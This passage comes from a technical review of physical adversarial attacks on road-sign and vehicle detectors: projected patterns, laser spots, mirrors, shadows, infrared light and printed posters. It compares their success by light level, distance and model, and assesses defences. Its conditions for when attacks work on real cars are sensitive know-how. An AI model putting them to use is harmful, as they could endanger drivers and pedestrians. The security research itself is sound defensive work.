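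Lisa-CNN, by contrast, failed on 57.5% of frames at 600 lux with the pattern optimised for it and on 5% to 27% with the others, so the optimised pattern still had a clear effect.

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that the attack is practical below about 400 lux, which they give as the light level at sunrise or sunset on a clear day. On an overcast day, the level at those hours is nearer 40 lux. The 400 lux limit is reasonable for YOLOv3 but too high for Mask R-CNN, which still recognised the sign in 86% of frames at 300 lux.

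### Distance from the camera to the sign

The camera's distance has a different effect from the projector's. When the camera moves back, less light from each point of the sign reaches the lens, but the sign's image on the sensor shrinks by the same factor, so the sign looks smaller without looking dimmer and r stays the same. The attacker does lose detail, because each pixel averages the light from a larger part of the pattern.

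SLAP addresses this loss by using large cells and optimising over many sign sizes. In the lecture theatre, the projector stayed 2 metres from the sign and only the camera moved, filming from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. At 120 lux, the patterns worked at all these distances and angles on three of the networks, and Mask R-CNN resisted somewhat better at short distances.

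The driving test used the same arrangement outdoors. Lovisotto and colleagues mounted the sign 2 metres high on a private road, put the projector about 2 metres in front of it and drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour with the headlights on. They ran the test shortly before sunset in early October, when the sign received about 120 lux. A phone in the car filmed the sign from 18 metres away until the sign left the picture at about 7 metres. Both classifiers failed on every frame, and YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN missed the sign in more than 77% of frames.

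For the outdoor test, Lovisotto and colleagues reused patterns computed in the lecture theatre at 120 lux without measuring the sign's colours again, so an attacker could prepare patterns for several light levels in advance. The reuse may also explain why the two detectors missed the sign less often than indoors, although the car started farther away than any indoor camera position.

The phone recorded 240 frames a second, so one drive from 18 to 7 metres gives roughly 600 to 950 nearly identical frames, and the effective sample is smaller than the frame count. The car was also moving slowly. At 50 kilometres an hour, it would cover the same 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, with more motion blur. The test does not show whether the networks would have recognised the sign from more than 18 metres away, where a faster car would need to start braking.

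The light on a sign can be much lower than the light in the open. Lovisotto and colleagues state that the day was clear, that sunset was at 6:23 pm, and that they recorded the 120 lux drive at about 5:40. By their own estimate, a clear sky gives about 400 lux even at sunset. A vertical sign can receive less than open ground does, especially if it faces away from the brightest part of the sky. The hours in which the attack works may therefore be longer on some signs than a general figure for daylight suggests. (They also drove at 190, 280 and 450 lux, but plotted those results as curves without giving overall rates.)

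Headlights had little effect in the driving test. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that European rules limit dipped headlights to about 22 lux on a sign 2 metres high and 9 metres away. Adding 22 lux to 120 lux would lower r from 7.7 to 6.6. Road signs have a coating that sends light back towards its source, so a camera in the car receives more of the headlights' light than the lux value implies. Lovisotto and colleagues expect high beams to spoil the pattern but did not test them.

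### A model car under a projector

Results are weaker on a car. Zhou and colleagues fitted a projected pattern to the curved back of a one-tenth-scale model car and measured how often two detectors missed the car with and without the attack. These averages are for an attack distance of 1.5 metres.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3, attack | YOLOv3, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack |
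|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 59% | 0% | 46% | 26% |
| 200 lux | 31% | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| 500 lux | 23% | 0% | 18% | 25% |

For YOLOv3, the projection caused the whole effect. For Mask R-CNN, it added 20 percentage points to the miss rate at 100 lux and 6 at 200 lux. At 500 lux, Mask R-CNN missed the car 18% of the time with the projection and more often without it. The extra light may have made the car easier to detect, or the difference may be noise.

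Zhou and colleagues also report success of "up to 100%", which they reached with YOLOv3 at 100 lux, at attack distances of 1.5 to 2 metres and with the camera within 7.5 degrees of straight on. The average over the full range of viewing angles at 1.5 metres was 59%. At 500 lux and 2 metres, YOLOv3 missed the unlit car more often at many angles, so its baseline miss rate was not always close to zero.

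Contrast alone cannot explain why the car was harder to hide than the sign. By its specifications, the projector could put 2,300 to 3,400 lux on the model at 1.5 metres, depending on the zoom. Projectors often emit less than their rating, as the one in the SLAP tests did. But even at half the lower value, r would have been above 12 in the 100 lux room, higher than in any of the SLAP tests. YOLOv3 still found the car in 41% of frames, even though Zhou and colleagues required a confidence of 0.6 for a detection, a stricter threshold than the 0.4 used for YOLOv3 in the SLAP tests.

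The shape of the target probably matters. The projection covered only a patch on the back of the car, leaving the wheels, roof and outline visible, whereas a pattern can cover the whole face of a flat stop sign. High contrast seems necessary for a projector attack, but not sufficient.

### Lasers by day

Hu and colleagues describe AdvLS, their laser-spot attack, as the first light-based attack to work in daytime. This is true only if shadow attacks do not count as light-based, because Zhong and colleagues' shadow attack, which the paper cites, had already worked in sunlight.

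The daytime evidence for AdvLS is 108 photographs of a stop sign with ten green spots on it. The published percentages are consistent with 36 photographs at each angle.

| Camera angle | Success rate | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 80.56% | 29 of 36 |
| 30 degrees | 77.78% | 28 of 36 |
| 45 degrees | 41.67% | 15 of 36 |

With so few photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the head-on rate is wide, from about 65% to 90%. The drop at 45 degrees is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not protect a car much. A driver sees a sign 3 metres to the side at 45 degrees only when it is 3 metres ahead. From more than about 5 metres back, the angle is less than 30 degrees, so the two higher rates matter more for an approaching vehicle.

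Hu and colleagues do not report the light level or the distances. "Daytime" can mean 1,000 lux under cloud or 100,000 lux in direct sun, and a spot that stands out under cloud may be faint in the sun. They compare their head-on success rate with AdvLB's outdoor rate of 77.43%, but without light measurements the comparison cannot show which laser works better in daylight.

The claim that lasers can work by day is physically plausible, because a laser concentrates its light on a tiny area. An ordinary low-power green pointer emits about 3 lumens. That would add 8 lux if spread over a whole 0.6-metre sign, but about 38,000 lux on a spot one centimetre wide, which would more than triple the light there on an 18,000 lux day. The beam also spreads very little over a few metres, so moving a laser back dims its spot much less than moving a projector back dims its image.

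A laser lights much less of the sign than a projected picture does, so the camera's distance matters more. Ten one-centimetre spots would cover only about 0.2% of a 0.6-metre sign. If that sign is 32 pixels wide in the image, each pixel covers a square nearly 2 centimetres wide. One spot fills less than a quarter of that square, so the pixel's light rises by only about half instead of tripling. When the camera is closer, the spot spans several pixels and may reach the camera's maximum value.

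### Mirrors, shadows and cloudy days

The mirror that Wang and colleagues used in RFLA avoids the projector's limit in another way, because the light it adds increases with the sunlight. It can almost double the light on a sunlit sign, so r is close to 2 whether the sun gives 30,000 lux or 100,000. The coloured sheet in front of the mirror absorbs some of the light and lowers r.

A contrast of 2 is slightly below the weakest contrast in the SLAP tests, at which YOLOv3 missed the sign in 17.8% of frames. Wang and colleagues still reported 81.25% success for RFLA in sunlight. The two results are compatible because RFLA was tested on printed photographs, with general-purpose classifiers that could choose among 1,000 labels. The results do suggest that hiding a stop sign from a detector would be difficult with a mirror, but RFLA's physical tests did not attempt this.

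*Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022), which also uses reflected light, reports a similar outdoor result, with success on 83.5% of 103 photographs of a street sign. Indoors, it reports success on all 30 photographs. Its optimised light did better than randomly chosen light in simulation, but the paper does not make that comparison for the outdoor photographs.

Shadows can produce much more contrast than a single mirror. At Zhong and colleagues' average shadow coefficient of 0.43, the example point with a lightness of 80 kept about 14% of its light, so the surface outside the shadow was about seven times as bright as the surface inside it. SLAP's projector reached a similar ratio of 7.7 at 120 lux. In full sun, a piece of cardboard can produce a contrast that a projector would need more than 100,000 lux to match. A stronger light source can even help the attack. In the lane-marking experiment,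 the driver-assistance system mistook brighter stripes for painted lines sooner.

Shadows and mirror reflections blur as the object or mirror moves farther from the sign. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so light from its two edges arrives at slightly different angles. The edge of a shadow therefore widens by about 9 millimetres for every metre between the sign and the object that casts it. A triangular shadow is fairly sharp when the object is 1 metre away. At 10 metres, its edge is about 9 centimetres wide, which is 15% of the width of a 0.6-metre sign. The edges of a shape reflected by a mirror blur in the same way.

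Shadow and mirror attacks both stop working when a cloud covers the sun, because diffuse light casts no clear shadow and gives a mirror no beam to redirect. But an overcast day provides about 1,000 lux, at which an 800 lux projector has an r of only 1.8, lower than any value in the SLAP tests. Of the methods tried outdoors, only lasers have an obvious physical advantage under an overcast midday sky. AdvLS may have been tested in such conditions, but there is no light measurement to confirm it.

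### Newer detectors and cameras

The SLAP and model-car experiments, which tested projector attacks at measured light levels, both used old networks, YOLOv3 (2018) and Mask R-CNN (2017). Three more recent studies cover newer models or other lighting conditions, but none uses visible light alone.

Zimmer and colleagues projected patterns in near-infrared light, which people cannot see but cameras without an infrared filter record. In simulation, they tried to make GTSRB-CNN classify German speed-limit signs as the lowest limit. The attack succeeded 96.1% of the time at 10 lux, 92.5% at 2,000 lux and 41.1% at 4,000 lux. Hiding signs from YOLOv8, a 2023 detector, was easier and succeeded more than 95% of the time at 3,000 lux.

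The physical tests of the infrared attack took place at an average of 1,000 lux, with the lamp 2 metres from the sign and the camera in most tests 4 to 9 metres away. A weaker lamp, tried first, had worked only up to 300 lux. With ten patterns for each kind of error, the attack succeeded every time indoors and 80% to 100% of the time in an outdoor car park. In a car moving at 30 kilometres an hour, the networks got the sign wrong in 84% to 98% of frames. The networks still recognised the signs under an infrared spot without a pattern, a control that most tests of visible light lack.

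These results confirm that an infrared lamp can compete with 1,000 lux of ambient light, but they do not apply directly to visible-light projectors, because lux measures only visible light. Many indoor lamps emit little infrared, so a room at 1,000 lux may be almost dark at the wavelengths this attack uses. Sunlight contains much more infrared, which could be one reason two of the error types succeeded less often outdoors.

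In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including the detector YOLO11. They placed a spinning row of infrared LEDs, which appears on camera as a solid glowing shape, in front of a sign. The device shines into the camera instead of lighting the sign, so it is not a light-based attack in the sense used here, but the tests are still informative about cameras.

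The LED attack often became stronger as the camera moved away from the stop sign. With a glowing circle 30 centimetres wide, YOLO11 recognised the sign in every frame at 5 metres, but missed it in 43.8% of frames at 10 metres and in all frames at 15 and 20 metres. With the LEDs off, YOLO11 made almost no errors. A car might therefore recognise the sign only when little time remains to brake. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, recognised the sign behind the same circle at every distance.

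Daylight stops this device because it shortens the camera's exposure, not because it reduces contrast. The exposure has to last for at least one full turn, or the picture contains only part of the shape. An exposure of 33 milliseconds, like the webcam's at 120 lux, requires about 30 turns a second, while a daylight exposure of 1 millisecond would require 1,000. Kühr and colleagues therefore ruled out tests in bright daylight and ran theirs indoors and at night. The same constraint applies to any attack that builds up its pattern over time.

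The third study, *SwitchPatch* (2025), uses coloured light to change the effect of a printed patch. The attack succeeded more often at night than by day, even though the optimisation allowed for changes in the strength of the coloured light. In *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous*, the classifier also gave its wrong label for one campus sign higher confidence at night than by day.

### Day and night compared

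The table lists the physical results for each light source. The success rates are not directly comparable because the targets, networks and counting rules differ. The table omits AdvLB's outdoor test because the light level is unknown.

| Light source | Darkness | Dusk or indoor light | Daylight | Distance | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector on a stop sign (Lovisotto and colleagues) | Not reported | 97–100% at 120 lux and 0.4–69% at 600 lux indoors; 77–100% on a road at about 120 lux | Not reported | Projector 2 m; camera 1–12 m indoors, 7–18 m on the road | One sign; at least 3,438 frames per pattern indoors |
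| Projector on a model car (Zhou and colleagues) | Not reported | YOLOv3: 59% at 100 lux, 23% at 500 lux | Not reported | Attack distance 1.5 m | One model car; number of frames not reported |
| Ten laser spots (Hu and colleagues) | Not reported | 100% indoors; lux not reported | 42–81%, depending on angle; lux not reported | Not reported | 25 photographs indoors, 108 outdoors |
| Sunlight from a mirror (Wang and colleagues) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 81.25%; lux not reported | Camera 2 m | 48 photographs of six prints |
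| Cast shadow (Zhong and colleagues) | 95–100% with a flashlight | Not reported | 100%; lux not reported | Camera moving towards the sign | Four signs with 100 frames each in darkness; one sign with 220 frames by day |

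## Are light-based attacks as strong as printed patches?

Printed patterns have worked better than light-based attacks in daylight, against unknown models and on production cars. Projected light can match them in dim conditions, and it lets the attacker choose when the attack happens and which car it affects. Which is stronger therefore depends on the measure. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues distinguish between how natural an attack looks, how reliably it causes errors, how hard it is to make, how well it works when the surroundings change, and whether it works on other models and objects.

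### Colour range

A patch covers the sign's own colours, while most projections onto a stop sign come out reddish, as Lovisotto and colleagues point out. Suppose a patch's black ink reflects 5% of the light and its white areas reflect 90%. The white then reflects 18 times as much light as the black, whatever the weather. To match that contrast on paint of a single colour, a projector would have to add 17 times the ambient light, which is 2,040 lux in a lecture theatre at 120 lux and 306,000 lux on a sunny day at 18,000 lux. Even a shadow in full sun reaches a contrast of only about seven to one.

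### The evidence for printed patches

The best-known early patches are the black and white stickers of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, RP2, first searches for the parts of a sign where a change affects the classifier most, and then optimises the stickers placed there:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M\delta\|_p+\text{NPS}(M\delta)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\big]$$

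Here δ is the change to the sign, and the mask M confines it to the stickers. The first term keeps the change small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term averages over many pictures x_i of the sign, with T_i fitting the stickers to each view. It is low when the classifier f gives the attacker's chosen label y*. SLAP's loss has much the same form, with a projector-camera model in place of the printing penalty.

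With these stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the wrong label the attackers had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) reports that a later version made the YOLOv2 detector err on stop signs.

Later tests have been less favourable to patches. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tested RP2 without access to the code that chooses its sticker positions, using the positions published for a stop sign instead. The stickers rarely worked, perhaps because those positions suited the original classifier better than the ones in the new tests. The attack became stronger when the study added another method's search for positions and allowed colours other than black and white.

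*REAP* (2022), a benchmark that adds simulated patches to pictures of real road signs, also found patches weaker than earlier work had suggested. A single 10-by-10-inch patch raised the share of signs that undefended detectors missed or misclassified by only 11 to 18 percentage points. Two 10-by-20-inch patches were much more effective, but they would cover about half the face of a 30-inch stop sign, compared with about 13% for the single patch. A projector can light the whole face, so comparisons between the two kinds of attack should account for the area covered.

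The strongest recent results come from printed posters rather than patches on a target object. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters, called DiffSign, that make a detector report a sign where there is none. The posters can hang on a billboard or the back of a vehicle. Ma and colleagues printed them 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported the intended sign.

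| Ambient light | Stop-sign poster | Speed-limit poster |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The stop-sign poster worked best in sunlight bright enough to wash out an ordinary projector, and worst at night. Ma and colleagues also ran a control that many studies of light-based attacks lack. When they removed the part of the objective that targets the detector, success in simulation fell to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed-limit signs, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the effect.

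*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that printed patches became less effective as light increased. It tested 30 kinds of patch at five light levels, using 540 photographed frames. Distance also weakened the patches, with the detector's average precision, an accuracy score, rising from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. The paper numbers the light levels from 1 to 5 without giving lux values, so it is hard to say why its lighting result differs from Ma and colleagues'. Strong light may have reflected off the prints or overexposed them.

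### Tests on the same model

The most direct comparison of light and patches took place in simulation. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three attacks on a ResNet18 trained on Chinese road signs: Zhong and colleagues' shadow, a small square patch based on an earlier Google design, and the paper's own patch, which follows the edge of the sign. Without an attack, the network correctly classified all 265 test pictures, five from each of 53 classes. All three attacks had the same number of optimisation rounds and allowed for random changes in viewing conditions.

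The shadow and the edge patch had similar success rates, and both beat the square patch. The edge patch's best rate on this network was 89.23%. The shadow search was at a disadvantage because it used only the network's outputs, while the patch methods could use the network's internals to compute which changes would help. But the shadow had a size advantage over the square patch, which covered only 24 by 24 pixels of a 128-by-128 picture, or 3.5%. A triangular shadow can cover far more. Ji and colleagues then printed signs with their edge patch and photographed them, but did not cast a real shadow for comparison.

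For their shadows, Zhong and colleagues reused the network designs from the sticker research, while Lovisotto and colleagues downloaded the trained networks from it. In every frame of SLAP's driving test at 120 lux, LISA-CNN failed to recognise the stop sign. The stickers' 84.8% success rate was measured by a stricter standard, because the network had to output one chosen label, while the projection succeeded whenever the network did not output "stop". The two drives also differed in light, speed and camera.

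None of these studies tested a patch and a light-based attack on the same real sign. A direct comparison would need to use the same camera path, covered area and definition of success for both attacks, at several light levels, with the untouched sign as a control.

### Comparisons without a rerun

Papers on light-based attacks often claim to beat an earlier attack by comparing their own success rate with one copied from the earlier paper. The papers on AdvLS, a laser-spot attack, and AdvNB, a neon attack, both by Hu and colleagues, do this with AdvLB's outdoor rate. Even if the conditions had been identical, their leads of three to four percentage points could be due to chance, because the AdvLS rate comes from 36 photographs and the AdvNB rate from 132.

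Both papers also list results at 30 and 45 degrees but leave AdvLB's entries blank. The AdvNB paper concludes that AdvLB cannot attack from various angles, but a blank entry means only that no result was available, and AdvLB's original outdoor test did allow for a range of angles.

Rerunning an attack can produce completely different results, as it did when Sun and colleagues tried AdvLB on simulated road signs. The same caution applies to patches, since RP2 did poorly with stickers at its published positions. The AdvLS and AdvNB papers don't compare their attacks' success with that of stickers. They compare how the attacks look in pictures and argue that light is harder to notice.

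### Transfer to an unknown model

An attacker who does not know which network a car uses needs an attack that transfers between networks. Lovisotto and colleagues tested for transfer by running their videos of projected patterns through other networks, including Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. The table gives the share of frames in which Google Vision did not report a stop sign.

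| Network the pattern was designed for | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 72.3% | 23.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 100% | 65.9% | 16.7% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 72.4% | 47.6% | 21.1% |
| Lisa-CNN | 77.1% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

These results are impressive in dim light, particularly because a sign counted as recognised even if Google Vision's confidence was only 0.01. But they cover only frames within 6 metres, because Google Vision missed most signs farther away even without an attack. Lovisotto and colleagues also sampled only one frame a second, which left fewer than 200 frames per pattern before they removed the distant ones.

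The results do not include Google Vision's error rate at the same short distances with the projector off. At 600 lux, it missed the sign at similar rates with all four patterns, and it missed the sign more often than YOLOv3 did even with the pattern designed for YOLOv3, so some of those misses were probably ordinary errors. But at 120 lux, patterns designed for the two classifiers hid the sign from Google Vision in about three quarters of frames, so strong projected light may disturb it even when the pattern was designed for another network. A test with plain white light from the same projector would have shown how much the details of the pattern mattered.

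Patterns transferred between the two detectors much less often in brighter ambient light. The pattern designed for YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4% of frames at 120 lux and 3.6% at 300 lux. The pattern designed for Mask R-CNN hid it from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames at 120 lux, 32.0% at 300 lux and 0.1% at 600 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that patterns designed for more complex models transfer better.

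Viewing angle also limits transfer. AdvNB's lights were optimised on ResNet50, and ten other classifiers each misclassified between 73% and 100% of the head-on photographs. At 45 degrees, they misclassified between 0% and 80%. The paper describes the transfer set as successful attacks only, but the percentages fit the whole outdoor set of 132 photographs, so it seems to include some that did not fool ResNet50.

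Printed patterns do not always transfer well to other detectors either. In simulation, Ma and colleagues tested SIB, an older poster whose designers optimised individual pixels against YOLOv3. It succeeded in 98.6% of cases on that detector but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on seven others. DiffSign's stop-sign poster, designed on YOLOv5, did much better. The table shows its success rate when viewed head-on in sunlight, averaged over distances up to 30 metres.

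| Detector | Success |
|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 94% |
| YOLOv4 | 64% |
| YOLOv5 (used in the design) | 92% |
| YOLOv11 | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN | 98% |
| DETR, a transformer | 99% |

Against YOLOv11, a detector from 2024, the attack's success rate fell from at least 95% within 15 metres to 41% between 20 and 25 metres. The 99% success rate against DETR also calls for some caution, because the same attack fooled it in only 42% of simulated cases. These results are still stronger evidence of transfer than any projector attack has produced in sunlight. The tasks differ, though, because SLAP has to hide a real sign and DiffSign has to create a false one.

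### Production cars

An attacker cannot inspect a production car's image-recognition network or the software around it. Even so, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* showed as early as 2019 that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. The researchers adapted the patterns to speed-limit signs to make them less noticeable.

Researchers later tested a range of published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not work reliably on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign and its location after detecting it.

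Because of this memory, an attack that hides a sign in most frames may still fail if the car recognises it in a few others. In SLAP's driving test, the two detectors missed the stop sign in more than 77% of frames, but a system with memory might have stored the sign during the rest. A laser flash near the end of the approach would fail if the car had already stored the sign from farther away. The light would have to hide the sign from the moment the car could first recognise it.

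The car's memory of signs helps an attacker who shows it a false one, because a brief detection may be enough. Ma and colleagues drove two production cars from leading brands past their posters, which imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and a "children crossing" sign, ten times in each scenario. Between runs, they drove the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear. A person in the back seat watched whether the false sign appeared on the car's display, and the posters succeeded in 97% of runs.

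Ma and colleagues also argue that memory could turn the stop-sign poster's night-time success in 47.8% of frames into complete success against the whole system. This is still a prediction, because they tested the production cars only on a sunny afternoon, and one of the two could not recognise stop signs at all.

None of the road-sign experiments above tested an optimised laser, projection or shadow on a production car's own recognition system. The lane-marking experiment used sunlight to steer a real car off course, but the car was running openpilot, which owners add themselves. Nassi and colleagues (2020) came closer by showing that a Tesla and a Mobileye driver-assistance unit could treat briefly shown or projected pictures as real objects. Those were recognisable pictures of the objects, not patterns designed to make a network misread something else. The results suggest that a short projection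 could create a false sign, but not that it could hide a real one.

### Access, timing and traces

The two kinds of attack place different demands on the attacker.

| | Printed patch | Projector or laser | Shadow or mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Must touch the sign once | Needs a clear line to the sign | Needs a position between the sun and the sign, or one that reflects sunlight onto it |
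| Equipment during the attack | None beyond the patch | Light source and power | Screen or mirror |
| Duration | Until someone removes it | While the light is on | While the sun is in the right place |
| Choice of victim | Affects every passing car | Can switch on for one car | Can appear for one car if someone moves the screen or mirror |
| Trace on the sign afterwards | The patch | None | None |

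Lovisotto and colleagues consider it a main advantage of projection that the attacker can choose the victim. A patch on a stop sign affects every passing car with a vulnerable system, and passengers may grow suspicious when cars keep failing to stop. They compare this to removing or covering the sign. A projector could target one vehicle and leave the sign unchanged afterwards, but it has to be nearby at the right moment. SLAP's projector stood about 2 metres from the sign, where any passing driver could have seen it.

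Some attacks combine ink with light, such as the patch of fluorescent ink described in *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which the attacker switches on with ultraviolet light. The attacker still needs access to the sign and leaves ink behind, and ambient light weakens the attack much as it weakens a projection. Attacks meant to hide a sign stayed above 80% success only below 500 lux, while attacks on classifiers stayed above 93% on all four models below 1,000 lux.

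DiffSign's posters do not require access to a real sign, so light-based attacks have no advantage over them in that respect. An attacker who puts a poster on a vehicle can also choose victims to some extent by driving in front of them.

### What people notice

Ma and colleagues showed 121 people pictures of printed attacks and asked whether the picture contained a real sign of the given type and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. A good attack of this kind should get a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second.

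| Picture | Saw a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | Not reported |
| SIB, optimised pixel by pixel | 21% | 12% |
| NDD, made with an image generator, without the word "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| NDD with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

DiffSign looked more ordinary than the other designs that people did not mistake for a sign, but most participants still thought it unlikely to appear in daily life. Only one design looked ordinary to most participants, and most also recognised it as a stop sign. The participants judged pictures, and a driver passing a poster in a few seconds might pay it less attention.

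The human evidence on light-based attacks is harder to compare with this. In the lane-marking experiment, viewers of simulated driving videos failed to notice the false stripes in 80% of clear-day trials. Those stripes were sunlight on a road, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a green laser or a coloured pattern on a stop sign. The experiment also measured whether people noticed the attack, whereas Ma and colleagues asked whether the picture looked ordinary.

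Hu and colleagues argue from example pictures that the light in AdvLS and AdvNB looks natural, and they report no test with observers. They write that people have difficulty telling AdvNB's lamps from ordinary neon light on a city street, which is plausible where there are neon signs but less so on a country road. They treat the light's brief appearance as a separate advantage, and this one does not depend on the setting.

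Ji and colleagues used image-similarity scores instead of human observers. On a common measure, where 1 means identical to the original, the small square patch scored 0.959, the edge patch 0.929 and the shadow 0.818. A brightly patterned square on a road sign is easy to spot, but it scored well largely because it left most of the picture unchanged. The shadow scored worse and changed a larger area, but a driver would not necessarily be more likely to notice it.

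## Which defences work against added light and shadows?

Several defences make light-based attacks harder, but none has stopped them reliably. A defence's test results depend on how much the attacker can adapt to it. In a replay test, researchers show the defended model images that were optimised to fool the undefended one. In a re-run test, they repeat the attack's search using the defended model's own outputs. Replay tests overstate how well a defence works, because almost any change to a model can stop a pattern fitted to the old version from working.

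### Training on random beams and shadows

The simplest defence is to train the model on images that include the attack's light or shadow. Duan and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with a random laser beam on half of its training images, and Zhong and colleagues retrained their two sign classifiers with a random shadow on every image. Both groups then re-ran their own attacks in digital tests.

| Model and attack | Failed attacks, before | Failed attacks, after | Queries, before | Queries, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
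|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, laser beam | 4.9% | 22.8% | 834 | 2,576 | 78.19% | 78.40% |
| LISA-CNN, shadow | 1.73% | 40.93% | 91 | 850 | 99.63% | 99.56% |
| GTSRB-CNN, shadow | 9.53% | 25.57% | 127 | 465 | 99.00% | 98.91% |

Retraining cut AdvLB's success rate from 95.1% to 77.2% and tripled the number of queries the attack needed. The extra queries would matter to someone attacking an online service that limits or charges for them, but not to someone with a copy of the model. The shadow attack still succeeded on 59% of US signs and 74% of German ones. Retraining did almost no harm to accuracy on ordinary images. ResNet50's accuracy rose by 0.21 percentage points, and Duan and colleagues suggest that the beams helped it to generalise, but a gain that small could easily come from the randomness of training.

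Random examples are weak training because most of them are harmless. If φ stands for the settings of a beam or shadow, T(x, φ) for the altered picture and 𝓛 for the model's error, training on random examples chooses the model's weights w to minimise an average over φ:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_w(T(x,\varphi)),y)\big]$$

The attacker looks for the single worst φ, so a matching defence would minimise the error there:

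$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\varphi}\ \mathcal{L}(f_w(T(x,\varphi)),y)\Big]$$

Suppose retraining cuts the share of random shadows that fool a classifier from 5% to 1%. The average error is much lower, but an attacker who can try 200 independent shadows still has an 87% chance of finding one that works.

Both groups knew this and chose random examples to save computing time. AdvLB takes 834 queries a picture, so running it once on each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would take about a billion queries, and training goes through the pictures many times.

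There is a cheaper compromise, which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested on small rotations and shifts of a picture. For each training image, they drew ten random transformations and trained only on the one that caused the largest error. This made training about six times slower. Against an exhaustive search for the worst rotation and shift, their best ImageNet model was 56% accurate, compared with 34% for a model trained on random transformations. (They also tried having a model vote over several transformed copies of each picture, which may account for part of the gain.)

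Laser beams and triangular shadows, like rotations, have only a few settings. Generating ten at random and training on the one the model handles worst should therefore work better than training on a single random one. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues tried this.

### General adversarial training

Adversarial training normally uses small changes to every pixel instead of simulated light. Lovisotto and colleagues tested it against SLAP, their projector attack on stop signs. They retrained both sign classifiers from scratch, adding examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction that increases the model's error:

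$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

If colour values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.2 moves each value up or down by a fifth of that range. Lovisotto and colleagues then replayed their indoor videos. The table shows the share of frames in which each classifier failed to recognise the sign, and includes results for a second defence, input randomisation.

| Network | Ambient light | No defence | Adversarial training | Input randomisation |
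|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gtsrb-CNN | 120 lux | 99.96% | 20.23% | 99.55% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 180 lux | 90.53% | 23.57% | 90.02% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 300 lux | 56.51% | 48.18% | 86.78% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 440 lux | 56.34% | 40.24% | 82.96% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 600 lux | 12.79% | 10.91% | 51.37% |
| Lisa-CNN | 120 lux | 100% | 0.06% | 100% |
| Lisa-CNN | 180 lux | 99.95% | 0.88% | 99.90% |
| Lisa-CNN | 300 lux | 99.81% | 0.00% | 99.98% |
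| Lisa-CNN | 440 lux | 98.44% | 0.59% | 99.95% |
| Lisa-CNN | 600 lux | 69.05% | 0.04% | 95.71% |

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can stop most of the attacks while lowering ordinary accuracy by 0.35 to 0.39 percentage points. They acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attacker. They optimised the patterns in the videos for the original networks and did not compute new ones for the retrained networks.

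Their appendix contains a control that undermines the conclusion. They also retrained both networks from scratch in the ordinary way, without any adversarial examples, and these networks failed in 0.0% of frames at every light level. At 120 lux, the pattern designed for Gtsrb-CNN fooled the original network in 99.9% of frames, the adversarially trained one in 16.1% and the ordinarily retrained one in none. (These figures come from the appendix, which differs slightly from the main results.)

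The retraining itself therefore explains the improvement, and for Gtsrb-CNN the adversarial examples seem to have made things worse. The original networks were downloaded from an earlier project, and Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that those networks were trained on pictures that were not varied enough. The control also shows something useful to defenders: a SLAP pattern can fail completely on a newly trained copy of the same network design. An attacker might need the exact weights, or at least a pattern optimised on several copies. But a network that resists a pattern made for another network may still be easy to fool with a pattern made for it, and only rerunning the attack against the retrained networks would show whether they are.

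### Looking for small, influential regions

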